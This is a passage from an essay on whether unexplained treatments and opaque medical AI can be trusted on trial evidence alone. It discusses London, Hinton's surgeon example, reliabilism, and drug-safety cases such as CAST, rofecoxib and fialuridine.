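London begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. The ancient Greeks used the word *techne* for practical skill backed by theory. Structural engineering is a good modern example. An engineer can say why a bridge needs a certain thickness of steel, calculate how it will behave under load, and tell the town council which features it could change to save money. These explanations let other people hold the engineer to account. If medicine is the same kind of skill, a doctor who relies on a program's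 unexplained output falls short of that standard.

Aristotle admired knowledge of causes, but he also noticed that people could do well without it. Someone who knows only that chicken is good for patients will do more for their health than a theorist who knows that lean meat is healthy but can't say which meats are lean. The best doctor knows both, but if a doctor can know only one, Aristotle preferred the particular fact, because action depends on it. He also warned against demanding a reason in every subject alike.

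London thinks the warning applies to medicine. Engineers can explain bridges because they know nearly all the causes that matter to a bridge. Medical theories are much less dependable, as surgeons learned when trials refuted the theory behind radical mastectomy. By London's figures, about half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 fail there, even after years of earlier testing. A good trial is usually better evidence than the theory that led to it, so a doctor who won't act on a trial without a theory is requiring weaker evidence to confirm stronger evidence.

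Doctors' judgement is often just as hard to explain. Patients in a clinic tend to differ from those in trials, so doctors adjust treatments for age, sex and other illnesses in ways that no trial has tested. Two equally qualified doctors may do this differently, and neither may be able to say exactly what led to their decision. London compares this to relying on a neural network in the doctor's head.

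The argument's best-known conclusion is that developers should not choose a simpler model over a more accurate, complex one just because people can follow it. Suppose 100,000 women have a breast scan and 1,000 of them have cancer. If the complex model finds 95% of the cancers and the simple one finds 90%, with the same number of false alarms, choosing the simple one means missing 50 more cancers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect a benefit that makes up for such losses.

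London also doubts that doctors gain much by seeing which clues a model uses. One model that predicted which patients would return to hospital treated a negative cocaine test as a sign of higher risk. Nobody would take the negative test for a cause, but other clues are easier to mistake for one. A well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk has led to a long argument over this kind of mistake. A doctor who can see which clues a model uses may feel able to use it for decisions that nobody has tested it on.

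London asks for extensive testing instead of explanations. Regulators should restrict each program to the task on which it has proved accurate. Developers should test it on data from varied settings, not just a collection of old scans, and then run a trial that compares it with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients. Its accuracy should be checked again as medical practice changes.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) object in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that this kind of argument presents a false choice, because developers can both test a program and explain it. They also think the comparison with drugs is misguided. Doctors put up with some unexplained drugs, but that is no reason to want more of them. They add that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because someone has to understand how the machines can go wrong.

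London can accept most of this, since London objects only to requiring an explanation. Cinà and colleagues make a point about the stage before the trial that is harder to answer. Trials are slow and expensive, and they report, without giving figures, that developers discard most models before testing because explanation techniques show them to be clinically implausible. If they are right, explanations help developers choose which models to test. That raises *p*, the share of tested candidates that work, and so makes each passed trial more convincing.

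### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made the case for accuracy in a tweet in February 2020. He asked people to suppose they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon that couldn't explain how it worked but cured 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cured 80%. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

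The example is stronger because it ends with what the law should allow. Someone might prefer the human surgeon but still hesitate to deny everyone else the better odds, since that would mean ten fewer cures for every hundred patients.

In a note to *The AI/ML Wars*, Mayo discusses a version of this choice and asks where the success rates come from, since the most difficult cases may go to the human. Suppose each surgeon operates on 1,000 patients. The AI gets 900 easy cases and cures 95% of them, and 100 hard ones and cures 45%, for a total of 900 cures. The human gets 400 easy cases and cures 98% of them, and 600 hard ones and cures 68%, for a total of 800. The human is better at both kinds of case but has the worse overall record.

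Assigning patients to the surgeons at random would solve this problem, so the strength of Hinton's example depends on the trial that produced the two cure rates. The example also leaves out some options. Mayo points out that a human faced with an odd case can abandon the formula and avert a disaster, and that people and machines now do well together. There may also be an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients and makes decisions people can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Mayo quotes, thinks such models are generally available and proposes banning black boxes in some high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well.

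But suppose the rates come from a fair trial, the patient resembles the people in it, and no better option exists. The human surgeon's ability to explain the operation is still worth something to the patient, but few people would double their risk of not being cured to get it.

### Reliable processes

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor is justified in believing an output nobody can explain if it comes from a reliable process. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing any optics.

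They first argue that explanations can't provide the trust people want from them. To explain a black box, developers often build a second program that describes what the first is doing, perhaps by colouring the parts of a scan that mattered most. A doctor must then trust this description, although the second program's workings may be just as hard to check.

Their own view, computational reliabilism, is easiest to see in their example of a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff can be justified in believing that a dose is right because the program reliably gets doses right. A lucky program could also have a run of correct answers, but its next answer would be less likely to be correct. Staff therefore need ways to tell reliability from luck, and Durán and Jongsma take four from earlier work on computer simulations:

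- checking the program's answers against known solutions and experimental data
- testing whether a result reflects the real world or is only a product of the model's own simplifications
- looking at the record of successes and failures with such programs
- asking experts to judge the program and its results

They then add transparency as a further sign of reliability and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that trust doesn't require it. Their view would be more consistent if transparency were useful evidence but not required when the other evidence of a program's reliability is strong.

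Durán and Jongsma also see a limit to what reliability can justify. Suppose a trustworthy program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous blood infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both doctors believe the program, and its output doesn't determine which risk to take. Doctors and parents still have to weigh the risks, but they would have to do so even if they understood the program perfectly.

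In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes reliabilism as an argument from consistency, like the one behind the Validation View. Grote isn't persuaded, mainly because a program's performance carries over to new settings much less well than a drug's effects do.

That objection does not apply to the migraine pill, and reliabilism fits the pill better than it fits the programs it was designed for. The belief that the pill works comes from a randomised trial. Anyone can read the trial's protocol and check its statistics, even though nobody understands what the pill does in the body.

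### Discovery and justification

In "Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery" (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that philosophers worry too much about opaque models because they pay too little attention to how scientists use them. Often a model only suggests where to look. If scientists then establish the result by other means, nobody has to trust the model, and its opacity does no harm.

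Duede relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, meaning how people establish that it is true. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, traces the terms to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Mo's examples include the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and penicillin, which was discovered by accident. Chemists accept the structure of benzene because of the evidence for it, not because Kekulé dreamed it.

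A more recent case is the work on knots that mathematicians and DeepMind published in 2021. A neural network learned to predict one property of a knot from several others, which suggested a connection nobody had noticed. The mathematicians worked out what the connection might be and proved a theorem about it. The proof would be valid even if the network had been faulty and its hint a coincidence.

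A clinical trial supports the migraine pill much as a proof supports a theorem, but less conclusively. A valid proof is conclusive wherever the idea came from, but a passed trial is weaker evidence if the model proposes mostly useless molecules. Scientists can allow for this without seeing inside the model, by checking how often its past proposals worked.

Duede's defence covers only some of the programs used in medical care. If a program suggests that a patient has a tumour and a biopsy confirms it, the program has only helped with discovery. But if doctors start treatment because of the program's output, that output is their justification, and they need a reason to trust the program itself.

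### The charge of a double standard

Optimists also accuse their critics of asking more of machines than of people. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton writes a "2" and asks what makes it a two. People can list some features if pressed, but he can always draw another two that has none of them. He thinks radiologists read scans in much the same way, recognising a tumour without knowing exactly how. People who explain such judgements often make up a plausible reason afterwards, so a rule against opaque decisions would exclude a lot of ordinary medicine.

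Doctors already rely on opaque machines. In *Building a house without foundations?*, a study based on interviews about intensive care in 24 countries, one doctor with a background in anaesthesia describes monitors that turn a patient's brain waves into a single number. The formulas are patented, and the doctors who use the monitors don't know them. Another doctor would be comfortable with an unexplainable system if there were evidence that it worked, but admits to being biased towards AI. A third expects everyone to be happy with the black box until it stops working or people use it on cases it wasn't meant for.

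The usual reply is that people can be questioned. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* agrees that the human brain is a black box, but says a patient can talk with a doctor and probe the parts of a decision that matter most. Mo adds that people who give unreliable explanations lose their reputation, and those who commit misconduct can lose their place in the profession. An AI system has no career to lose, and its answers may not reflect how it reached its result.

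These are real differences, but they don't show that doctors' explanations are accurate. Fear for their reputation makes people careful, and questioning can bring out a fact that the doctor missed, but neither shows the doctor how their brain recognised a tumour. If the aim is accountability, a hospital can be held responsible for the programs it uses and a company for the drugs it sells. The critics' reply is strongest where a conversation changes the decision, as it might when a patient tells the doctor that a short recovery matters more than a slightly better chance of cure.

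### The cost of waiting

Suppose a new treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, but regulators hold it back for three years while laboratories look for an explanation of how it works. In that time, 30,000 people die whom the treatment would have saved. The delay is justified only if finding the explanation prevents greater harm.

Suppose also that a million patients a year would take the treatment, so that it saves one in every hundred. Let *q* be the chance that the treatment actually kills more people than it saves, despite its trial results, and let *H* be the net number of deaths it would then cause each year. If laboratories keep looking for the mechanism either way, and doctors would stop using the treatment as soon as they found the fault, waiting saves lives on average only if

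*qH* > 10,000(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 5%, *H* must exceed 190,000, which is 19% of everyone treated. If *q* is 20%, it must exceed 40,000, or 4%. A trial large enough to show that a treatment saves one patient in a hundred would be very unlikely to miss harm on that scale. It could easily miss a fatal reaction in one patient in 5,000, but that reaction would kill only 200 people a year, far fewer than the treatment would save.

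The calculation is least convincing for harms that appear only after the trial ends. If a drug causes cancer after ten years, even a very large one-year trial won't show it, and stopping the drug later won't undo the damage to people who have already taken it. Knowing the mechanism might give doctors a warning in time.

This argument could also prove too much, because a similar calculation seems to count against trials. A Phase 3 trial takes years, and some patients who could have benefited die before it ends. Optimists reasonably reply that trials often change the decision about whether to use a treatment. If half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 fail, skipping it would put many useless or harmful drugs on the market. An explanation that arrives after a successful trial is worth waiting for only if it would also change the decision often enough. If it would lead doctors to abandon one treatment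 in a hundred, a three-year wait for all of them is very hard to defend.

Three years may also be far too short. A strict rule against unexplained drugs would have denied patients lithium from 1949 to the present.

However, few new treatments save 10,000 lives a year. Many are slightly better than an existing drug, and delaying one of those does much less harm. American law doesn't impose this wait, and the maker of an unexplained pill is more likely to lose time on a second trial, which the FDA may ask for. If the drug works, people also die during that delay, but it is easier to justify because a second trial directly tests whether the drug helps patients.

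### What the argument needs

The optimists' argument holds for a particular treatment if the trial was randomised, well run and large enough, and measured something patients care about or a surrogate that reliably predicts it. The people who will take the treatment must be similar enough to those in the trial. Any harm the trial could have missed must be small compared with the benefit, or someone must be able to detect it after approval and act quickly. There must also be no equally good treatment that doctors understand better, and little chance that an explanation available soon would reverse the decision to use the treatment.

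Doctors must also use the same product that the trial tested, which is harder to ensure for a program that its maker keeps updating than for a pill.

Some enthusiasts for medical AI would weaken the first of these conditions. David Naylor, a physician and former president of the University of Toronto who worked with Hinton to make the case to doctors, lists the belief that "we need randomized trials for everything" among the forces slowing adoption. According to the University of Toronto, he argues that most of these programs are diagnostic tests or predictive scores, which need careful validation but can't reasonably be tested the way drugs are. That may be right about some programs, but anyone who takes this view can't also cite drugs that passed randomised trials as a reason to trust programs that haven't.

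The migraine pill does well on most of these conditions. Its trial counted days of migraine, which is what patients want to reduce. The main doubt is whether the trial missed any harms. People with chronic migraine might take the pill for decades, and a trial of 2,000 patients can't rule out a harm that is rare or slow to appear. Migraine is also rarely fatal, so even a small risk of death could outweigh the benefit for many patients.

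## The case that a passed trial does not make a treatment safe

If half of the 2,000 patients in the migraine trial took the pill, nearly everything doctors know about its side effects comes from those 1,000 people. Critics concerned with safety accept that the trial shows the pill relieves migraine. But a trial is much better at measuring a benefit researchers chose in advance than at revealing a harm nobody expected.

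### Harms too rare for a trial to show

If none of the 1,000 patients had liver failure, the risk could still be well above zero. When each patient has the same risk *r*, the chance that all *n* patients escape is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the highest risk that fits a clean result is the one for which

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

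Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the migraine pill, it means up to 3 patients in 1,000 could have liver failure even though nobody in the trial did. If a million people took the pill, that would be up to 3,000 cases.

Even a larger trial can easily miss a rare reaction. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10,000 and 3,000 patients take the drug. The chance that none of them has the reaction is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, yet the drug would cause about 100 cases among a million users. The company would need to treat 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and one case would be weak evidence against the drug, because livers also fail for other reasons. Trials are rarely close to that size. According to The Hospitalist, most of the trials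 on which the FDA bases its approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

Harms that look like a common illness can be even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of the people in a trial would have a heart attack within a year without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.3%. With 1,500 patients in each group, researchers should expect about 15 heart attacks on placebo and 19 or 20 on the drug, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among a million users, the drug would cause 3,000 extra heart attacks a year. Few doctors would suspect the drug, since they see heart attacks all the time.

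Knowing the mechanism would help with only some of these harms. A rare liver reaction may have nothing to do with how the pill stops migraines, so researchers who fully understood that effect might still not foresee the reaction.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A trial can also be large enough and still measure the wrong thing. After a heart attack, the heart's main pumping chambers often produce extra beats. Patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly, and an extra beat can set off a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. By the 1980s several drugs could suppress extra beats, and doctors prescribed these drugs widely because they believed this would save lives.

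The trials behind these drugs mostly counted extra heartbeats, a surrogate endpoint, instead of deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of how this happened. The FDA and the drug companies held a conference to decide what the trials should measure. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the expert panel, had financial support from several of the companies and, on Holman's account, kept critics from debating whether suppressing extra beats would prevent deaths. The FDA accepted extra beats as the endpoint, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing them wasn't guaranteed to help patients.

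There had already been warnings. In 1980 the British cardiologist John Hampton and colleagues gave lorcainide, a drug of this type, to 48 patients who had just had a heart attack, and a placebo to 47 others. As Hampton recalled in the James Lind Library in 2015, the drug reduced serious rhythm disturbances, but nine patients taking it died, compared with one on placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than two trials in a hundred. But the team had set out to study heart rhythm, and under the usual rules of trial design, a difference in an outcome not specified in advance was only a hypothesis for later research. They put the deaths down to chance. Several journals rejected their paper, and it didn't appear until 1993. A 1983 review of existing trials by other researchers found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs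 to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*.

The US government's heart institute ran trials to find out. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes a pilot study of 500 patients, too few to show any effect on deaths, and a full trial that began in June 1987. The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and kept only those whose extra beats subsided. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. By the standard of the time, the drugs worked in every patient who entered the randomised part of the trial.

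In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving patients two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many were dying. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that one year after randomisation, 90% of patients on the drugs were alive, compared with 95% on placebo, which is one extra death for every 20 patients. The researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped early because of excess deaths in that part of the trial too.

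The investigators couldn't explain why the drugs had killed people. Nonfatal heart problems were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor prescribing these drugs would have seen fewer extra heartbeats and nothing unusual until a patient died. Testing Treatments cites an estimate that such drugs caused tens of thousands of early deaths a year in the United States at the peak of their use in the late 1980s.

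Optimists can fairly cite this trial as support. Doctors had relied on a theory of how extra beats lead to death, and a randomised trial that counted deaths proved them wrong without explaining why. The philosopher Jeremy Howick reads the case this way. Holman replies that experts had never agreed on the theory. Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who did much to promote it, thought only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. On Holman's reading, the companies made a contested idea look settled, so the case is weak evidence about how far doctors should trust mechanisms in general.

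Either reading is a problem for the optimists, because the drugs had passed the trials that regulators asked for. A surrogate is useful only if changing it the way a particular drug does also changes the patient's outcome. With imatinib, doctors could trust blood counts because they knew how the drug worked. If nobody knows how a drug improves a blood value, it is much harder to tell whether the improvement will help the patient. An unknown mechanism is therefore a more serious weakness when the trial measured a surrogate.

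### Harms that take time

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, had a well-understood target. Like aspirin, it stops the body from making prostaglandins, but it was meant to be easier on the stomach because it blocks mainly COX-2, one of the two enzymes involved. *Elevated Ratio of Urinary Metabolites of Thromboxane and Prostacyclin* notes that the fairly short arthritis trials of such drugs had shown no increase in heart problems.

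Regulators in the United States and Europe approved rofecoxib in 1999. A trial the next year compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller. About 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. The first explanation was that naproxen protects the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib was causing them. The FDA added a warning to the label in 2002, but the drug stayed on sale.

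A trial testing whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the bowel compared the drug with placebo in 2,586 patients. After three years, 3.6% of those on rofecoxib had suffered a heart attack, stroke or other problem caused by a clot, compared with 2.0% on placebo. NEJM Clinician reports that the difference became apparent only in the last 18 months, so a trial half as long could have been reassuring. The maker withdrew the drug in September 2004.

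By then more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, suggest that it may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes, based on applying the trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. That is probably too high, since many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks, but even a tenth of that number, 130,000, would be a disaster.

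Moslemzadeh and colleagues also used British family doctors' records to study how soon the raised risk could have been noticed. One method compared what each patient was taking just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with what the same patient had taken earlier. It showed a raised risk within two years of the drug's launch. Another method, which compared patients who had these events with similar patients who didn't, took three years to show it. Over the whole period, the estimated increase in risk was 83% with the first method and 18% with the second.

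This is encouraging for optimists who rely on post-market surveillance, but the researchers knew which harm to look for. Someone searching the records in 2001 for every possible harm of every new drug would have found many false alarms. With an idea of how rofecoxib might do damage, they would have known where to look first. According to *Thrombosis Is Reduced by Inhibition of COX-1*, scientists had already suggested that COX-2 inhibitors might promote clots before trial results supported the idea.

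Their explanation may have been wrong. The usual account is that COX-2 inhibitors make the lining of blood vessels produce less prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots. But healthy vessel linings appear to contain little COX-2, and the drugs may cause harm by raising blood pressure and making the body retain fluid. Even a partly wrong explanation can help doctors identify the organ at risk.

Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, shows that a lethal drug can look good for eight weeks, though it never passed its trials or reached the market. In earlier trials, patients took it for two or four weeks, with mostly mild side effects and a sharp fall in the amount of virus in their blood. In 1993, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health began giving it to 15 patients for a planned 24 weeks. In the 13th week, one patient's liver suddenly failed. The doctors stopped the drug at once, but Mckenzie,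 Fried and colleagues (1995), in *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (fiau)*, report that seven patients developed severe liver damage. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants.

In the earlier trials, some patients' liver enzymes had risen, which normally suggests liver damage. But the same rise often happens when the immune system is clearing hepatitis B, so the doctors took it as evidence that the drug was working. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) found this understandable and judged the trials well conducted. It also identified the first death that was, in hindsight, clearly from the drug, that of a man of 59 who died four months after a 28-day course. Animal tests had not revealed the risk of liver failure. According to *TGN1412*, researchers had tested fialuridine in mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks,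 at up to a hundred times the human dose.

Scientists later worked out why. Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, which is how it stops the virus from copying itself. Jolly, Douglas and colleagues (2020) explain in *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* that in humans, a transporter protein also carries the drug into mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy and have their own DNA. When several units of the drug end up side by side in that DNA, the enzyme that copies the DNA can't continue. The transporter doesn't carry the drug into mitochondria in the test animals, so they survived.

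This explanation let Jolly and colleagues look for a laboratory test that would have caught the problem. They chose human liver cells that contain the transporter and survive for weeks in a dish. The damage to mitochondria became visible after two weeks of treatment. Such a test could screen other drugs that resemble the building blocks of DNA, several of which are still in development. An explanation that comes too late for one drug's patients can therefore protect patients who take later drugs. The optimists leave out this benefit when they calculate the harm done by waiting.

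### Patients unlike those in the trial

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright make a more general argument in "Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials" (2018). The great advantage of randomisation is that it lets researchers estimate a treatment's average effect in the participants without knowing what else affects the outcome. But to predict what the treatment will do for other people, researchers need to know what its effect depends on and whether those conditions hold for those people. The trial doesn't supply that knowledge, because it is designed to work without it.

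Suppose the migraine pill prevents eight days of migraine a month in people whose gut bacteria turn it into its active form, and does nothing for anyone else. If three quarters of trial participants have the right bacteria, the average benefit is six days. In a country where only a quarter of people have them, it is two days. Both averages are correct, but no one could predict the second from the first alone. An average can also hide harm, since a drug that helps nine people a lot and makes the tenth worse may still look excellent.

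Deaton and Cartwright's argument requires only partial knowledge of how a treatment works. Doctors who knew that the pill works only in people with certain bacteria could test patients for those bacteria, even if they had no idea what the pill's active form did in the brain. A new trial in the second country would also reveal the lower average. But there are far too many kinds of patient to run a separate trial for each, and researchers need some causal knowledge to choose which differences to test.

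This matters for safety because the people who take a drug are often sicker than the people it was tested on. Hampton noticed that his own patients always seemed to be older than the people in trials and to have several diseases at once. It can be as hard to extrapolate a drug's harms to other patients as its benefits. Flecainide killed patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which included only people who had had heart attacks. Many doctors then avoided the drug in people with quite different heart conditions, which *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues often went beyond the evidence. Since nobody knew why the drug had killed patients in the trial, doctors had no good way to tell who else would be in danger.

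There is some evidence that trial results usually carry over to everyday use. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 studies of products in everyday use, 22 of which looked at effectiveness. None of the 22 had results that differed significantly from those of the Phase 3 trials. The studies had no comparison groups, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the drugs. Still, if trial results often failed to carry over, at least a few of the 22 should have differed.

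### How often problems appear after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% of them had at least one safety problem serious enough to prompt action over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The 123 problems led the FDA to add 61 boxed warnings, the strongest kind a label can carry, and to issue 59 safety communications, and led companies to withdraw three products. According to Fricker, a product's first problem typically came 4.2 years after approval.

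A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 had some safety action afterwards. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the drugs (23%). The two studies' results are therefore closer when only these more serious actions are counted, although the cancer drugs had less time for problems to appear.

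A newly approved drug has roughly a one in three chance of a significant safety problem within about a decade. Optimists can answer that doctors kept using almost all of these drugs, with more care, because the benefits still outweighed the harms. In Downing's study, only 1.4% left the market for safety reasons, while Moslemzadeh and colleagues put the eventual share for new drugs at about 4%. But these figures reflect only the harms that someone noticed, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite estimates that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions.

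The rate of safety events depends partly on how much testing comes before approval. Downing and colleagues found more safety events among products with accelerated approval, and *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that such approvals often rest on fewer and shorter trials.

### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries less about any single treatment than about what happens as unexplained ones accumulate. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2019) compares the answers of machine learning to those of a Magic 8-Ball that happens to be consistently right. People who use such an answer without looking for the theory behind it take on what he calls intellectual debt, which lasts until someone finds the explanation. John Vane explained how aspirin works after about 70 years of use, but how lithium works is still unexplained.

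Zittrain thinks such debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. The danger grows as unexplained drugs accumulate, because a patient may take several at once and nobody can predict from theory how they will interact. Unless someone tests the combinations, doctors find out when patients fall ill. Twenty drugs form 190 possible pairs and 200 drugs form 19,900, so ten times as many drugs means about a hundred times as many pairs to test. Zittrain describes the growth as exponential, which is true if one counts combinations of every size (20 drugs allow more than a million), but few patients take more than a handful of drugs together.

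For drugs, his argument is weaker than it looks, because many interactions depend on how the body gets rid of a drug rather than on how the drug treats the disease. If one drug blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down another, the second can build up to a dangerous level. Chemists can find out which enzymes break down the migraine pill without knowing how it stops migraines, and then warn patients about every drug that affects those enzymes. But they can't foresee the interactions in which two drugs act on the same process in the body, such as when both slow the heart.

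Zittrain's argument fits computer programs better. His best example comes from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing rules for a textbook about flies. Each day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Together they raised the price by about 27% a day, until the book cost more than $1.7 million. Both rules were simple, and each seller could have explained their own, so the example doesn't show that opacity is dangerous. Nobody had checked what the two programs would do together, and that check is much harder when the systems are unexplained.

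His remedy is a public record of where society relies on answers that nobody can explain, so that researchers know which ones to explain first. Drug labels in the United States already provide part of this record, because a maker that doesn't know how its drug works has to say so.

### What AI adds

Chemists have always chosen molecules by what they can measure. AI lets them search far more molecules and optimize much harder for the same measurements, which can make the difference between a good score and a good drug matter more.

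The heart drugs show how much harm this can do. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, beta-blockers were the only drugs for irregular heartbeats that trials had shown to reduce deaths after a heart attack. But Hampton and colleagues had lost interest in beta-blockers because they found that the drugs had little or no effect on the irregular beats. An AI trained in 1980 to find drugs that suppress extra beats would have rejected the ones that save lives and recommended ones like encainide and flecainide, and a better AI would have done so more reliably.

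Some of this is ordinary statistics. Suppose an AI scores molecules for how well they should work, and half of the variation in the scores is error. Then, on average, about half of the top molecule's lead over the rest is error. Searching a million molecules instead of a hundred still finds a better one, but its score overstates how well it works by a larger amount.

An AI's search makes a hidden harm more likely if the harm tends to accompany what the AI is optimising. If 2% of all molecules carry an unmeasured risk to the heart and the risk is unrelated to the score, about 2% of the top scorers will carry it too. But if whatever makes a molecule score well also strains the heart, the share among top scorers could be 20%, and a more thorough search will pick from that group more often. Insilico's chemists could fix the poor solubility of early versions of rentosertib because they had measured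 it, but nobody can correct for a side effect that takes ten years to appear and that no one has thought to measure.

The IQVIA figures on Phase 1 give no sign that AI-designed drugs are more dangerous than other drugs. But Phase 1 trials are too short to reveal harms that develop slowly, and no AI-designed drug has yet been in wide use long enough to reveal them either.

An AI without a long record needs an independent check, and a randomised trial is normally an excellent one. The trial is less independent if it measures the same blood value that the AI chose the molecule to lower. Passing then shows that the AI met its designers' goal, but not that the goal was the right one. The case for measuring deaths, strokes or days of pain instead of surrogates such as blood values is therefore stronger for AI-designed drugs than for older ones. An explanation of how the drug works can be a further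 check, but only if the evidence for it comes from another source, such as experiments on the drug's target, because a plausible explanation from the same AI adds very little.

### Drugs with known mechanisms

Optimists have a good reply, which is that the critics' best examples are drugs people thought they understood. Rofecoxib blocked the enzyme its makers intended, and fialuridine attacked the virus as its inventors had hoped. Cardiologists chose encainide and flecainide because of a theory. In each case, scientists knew how the drug produced its intended effect and were surprised by another one. These cases show that trials miss harms, but not that they miss more of them in unexplained drugs.

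To show that, someone would have to compare safety problems in drugs with and without a known mechanism. Downing and colleagues didn't make this comparison. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* lists the characteristics they recorded, which include the type of drug, the area of medicine and the speed of the FDA's review, but not whether anyone knew how the drug worked. Their results give conflicting hints. Psychiatric drugs, many of which scientists understand poorly, had more safety problems than average. But so did biological products, and many of those are antibodies designed to bind to one known target.

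Data of this kind may be too thin to answer the question anyway. If 7% of approved drugs have no known target, as one older estimate suggests, about 16 of Downing's 222 drugs would have none. At the average rate, about five of those 16 would have a safety problem. If drugs without a known target were much riskier, and half of them had problems, the number would be eight, and a difference of three drugs could easily be luck.

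A doctor choosing between the migraine pill and an equally new rival with a textbook mechanism therefore has no figures to show that the rival is safer. The length of time a drug has been in use is a more helpful guide. Half of the first safety problems in Downing's study came to light within about four years of approval, so a drug that millions of people have taken for a decade without trouble is probably safer than either, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

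## The case that science needs understanding as well as results

Suppose the migraine pill has been on sale for ten years, millions of people have taken it, and nobody has found a hidden harm. Critics who worried about its safety would have few objections left. Others would still think something is missing, because nobody knows why the pill works and they consider that understanding one of the aims of science.

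Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make the fullest recent case for this view. They assume that AI does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less wasted effort. This concedes a lot to the other side, but an argument that relied on the mistakes of today's models would no longer hold once the models improved. They ask readers to imagine an oracle that correctly answers any question, with a vaccine, a proof or the structure of a protein, but never explains its answers. They think people should use those answers, but nobody in that world could explain why the vaccine works or continue doing science if the oracle disappeared.

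### What counts as understanding

People can learn a fact by being told it. If a reliable friend tells you the bridge is closed, you know it's closed. Understanding is harder to pass on, because you have to grasp for yourself how the parts of an explanation fit together. Heidari and Mohseni say that one indispensable aim of science is "durable collective human understanding", which they define as a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works, spread across its members and maintained by teaching new members. People show they have it by explaining, predicting and contesting claims about the world.

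Because the understanding is collective, no one person has to understand everything. A chemist can explain how imatinib fits its target, and a blood specialist can explain what happens to the patient's white cells. The understanding must also be durable, so a field whose last experts are about to retire doesn't have it. The most contestable word is "human", which excludes an AI's own understanding. The reason given is that understanding is supposed to help people decide what to do, and it can't if only a machine has it.

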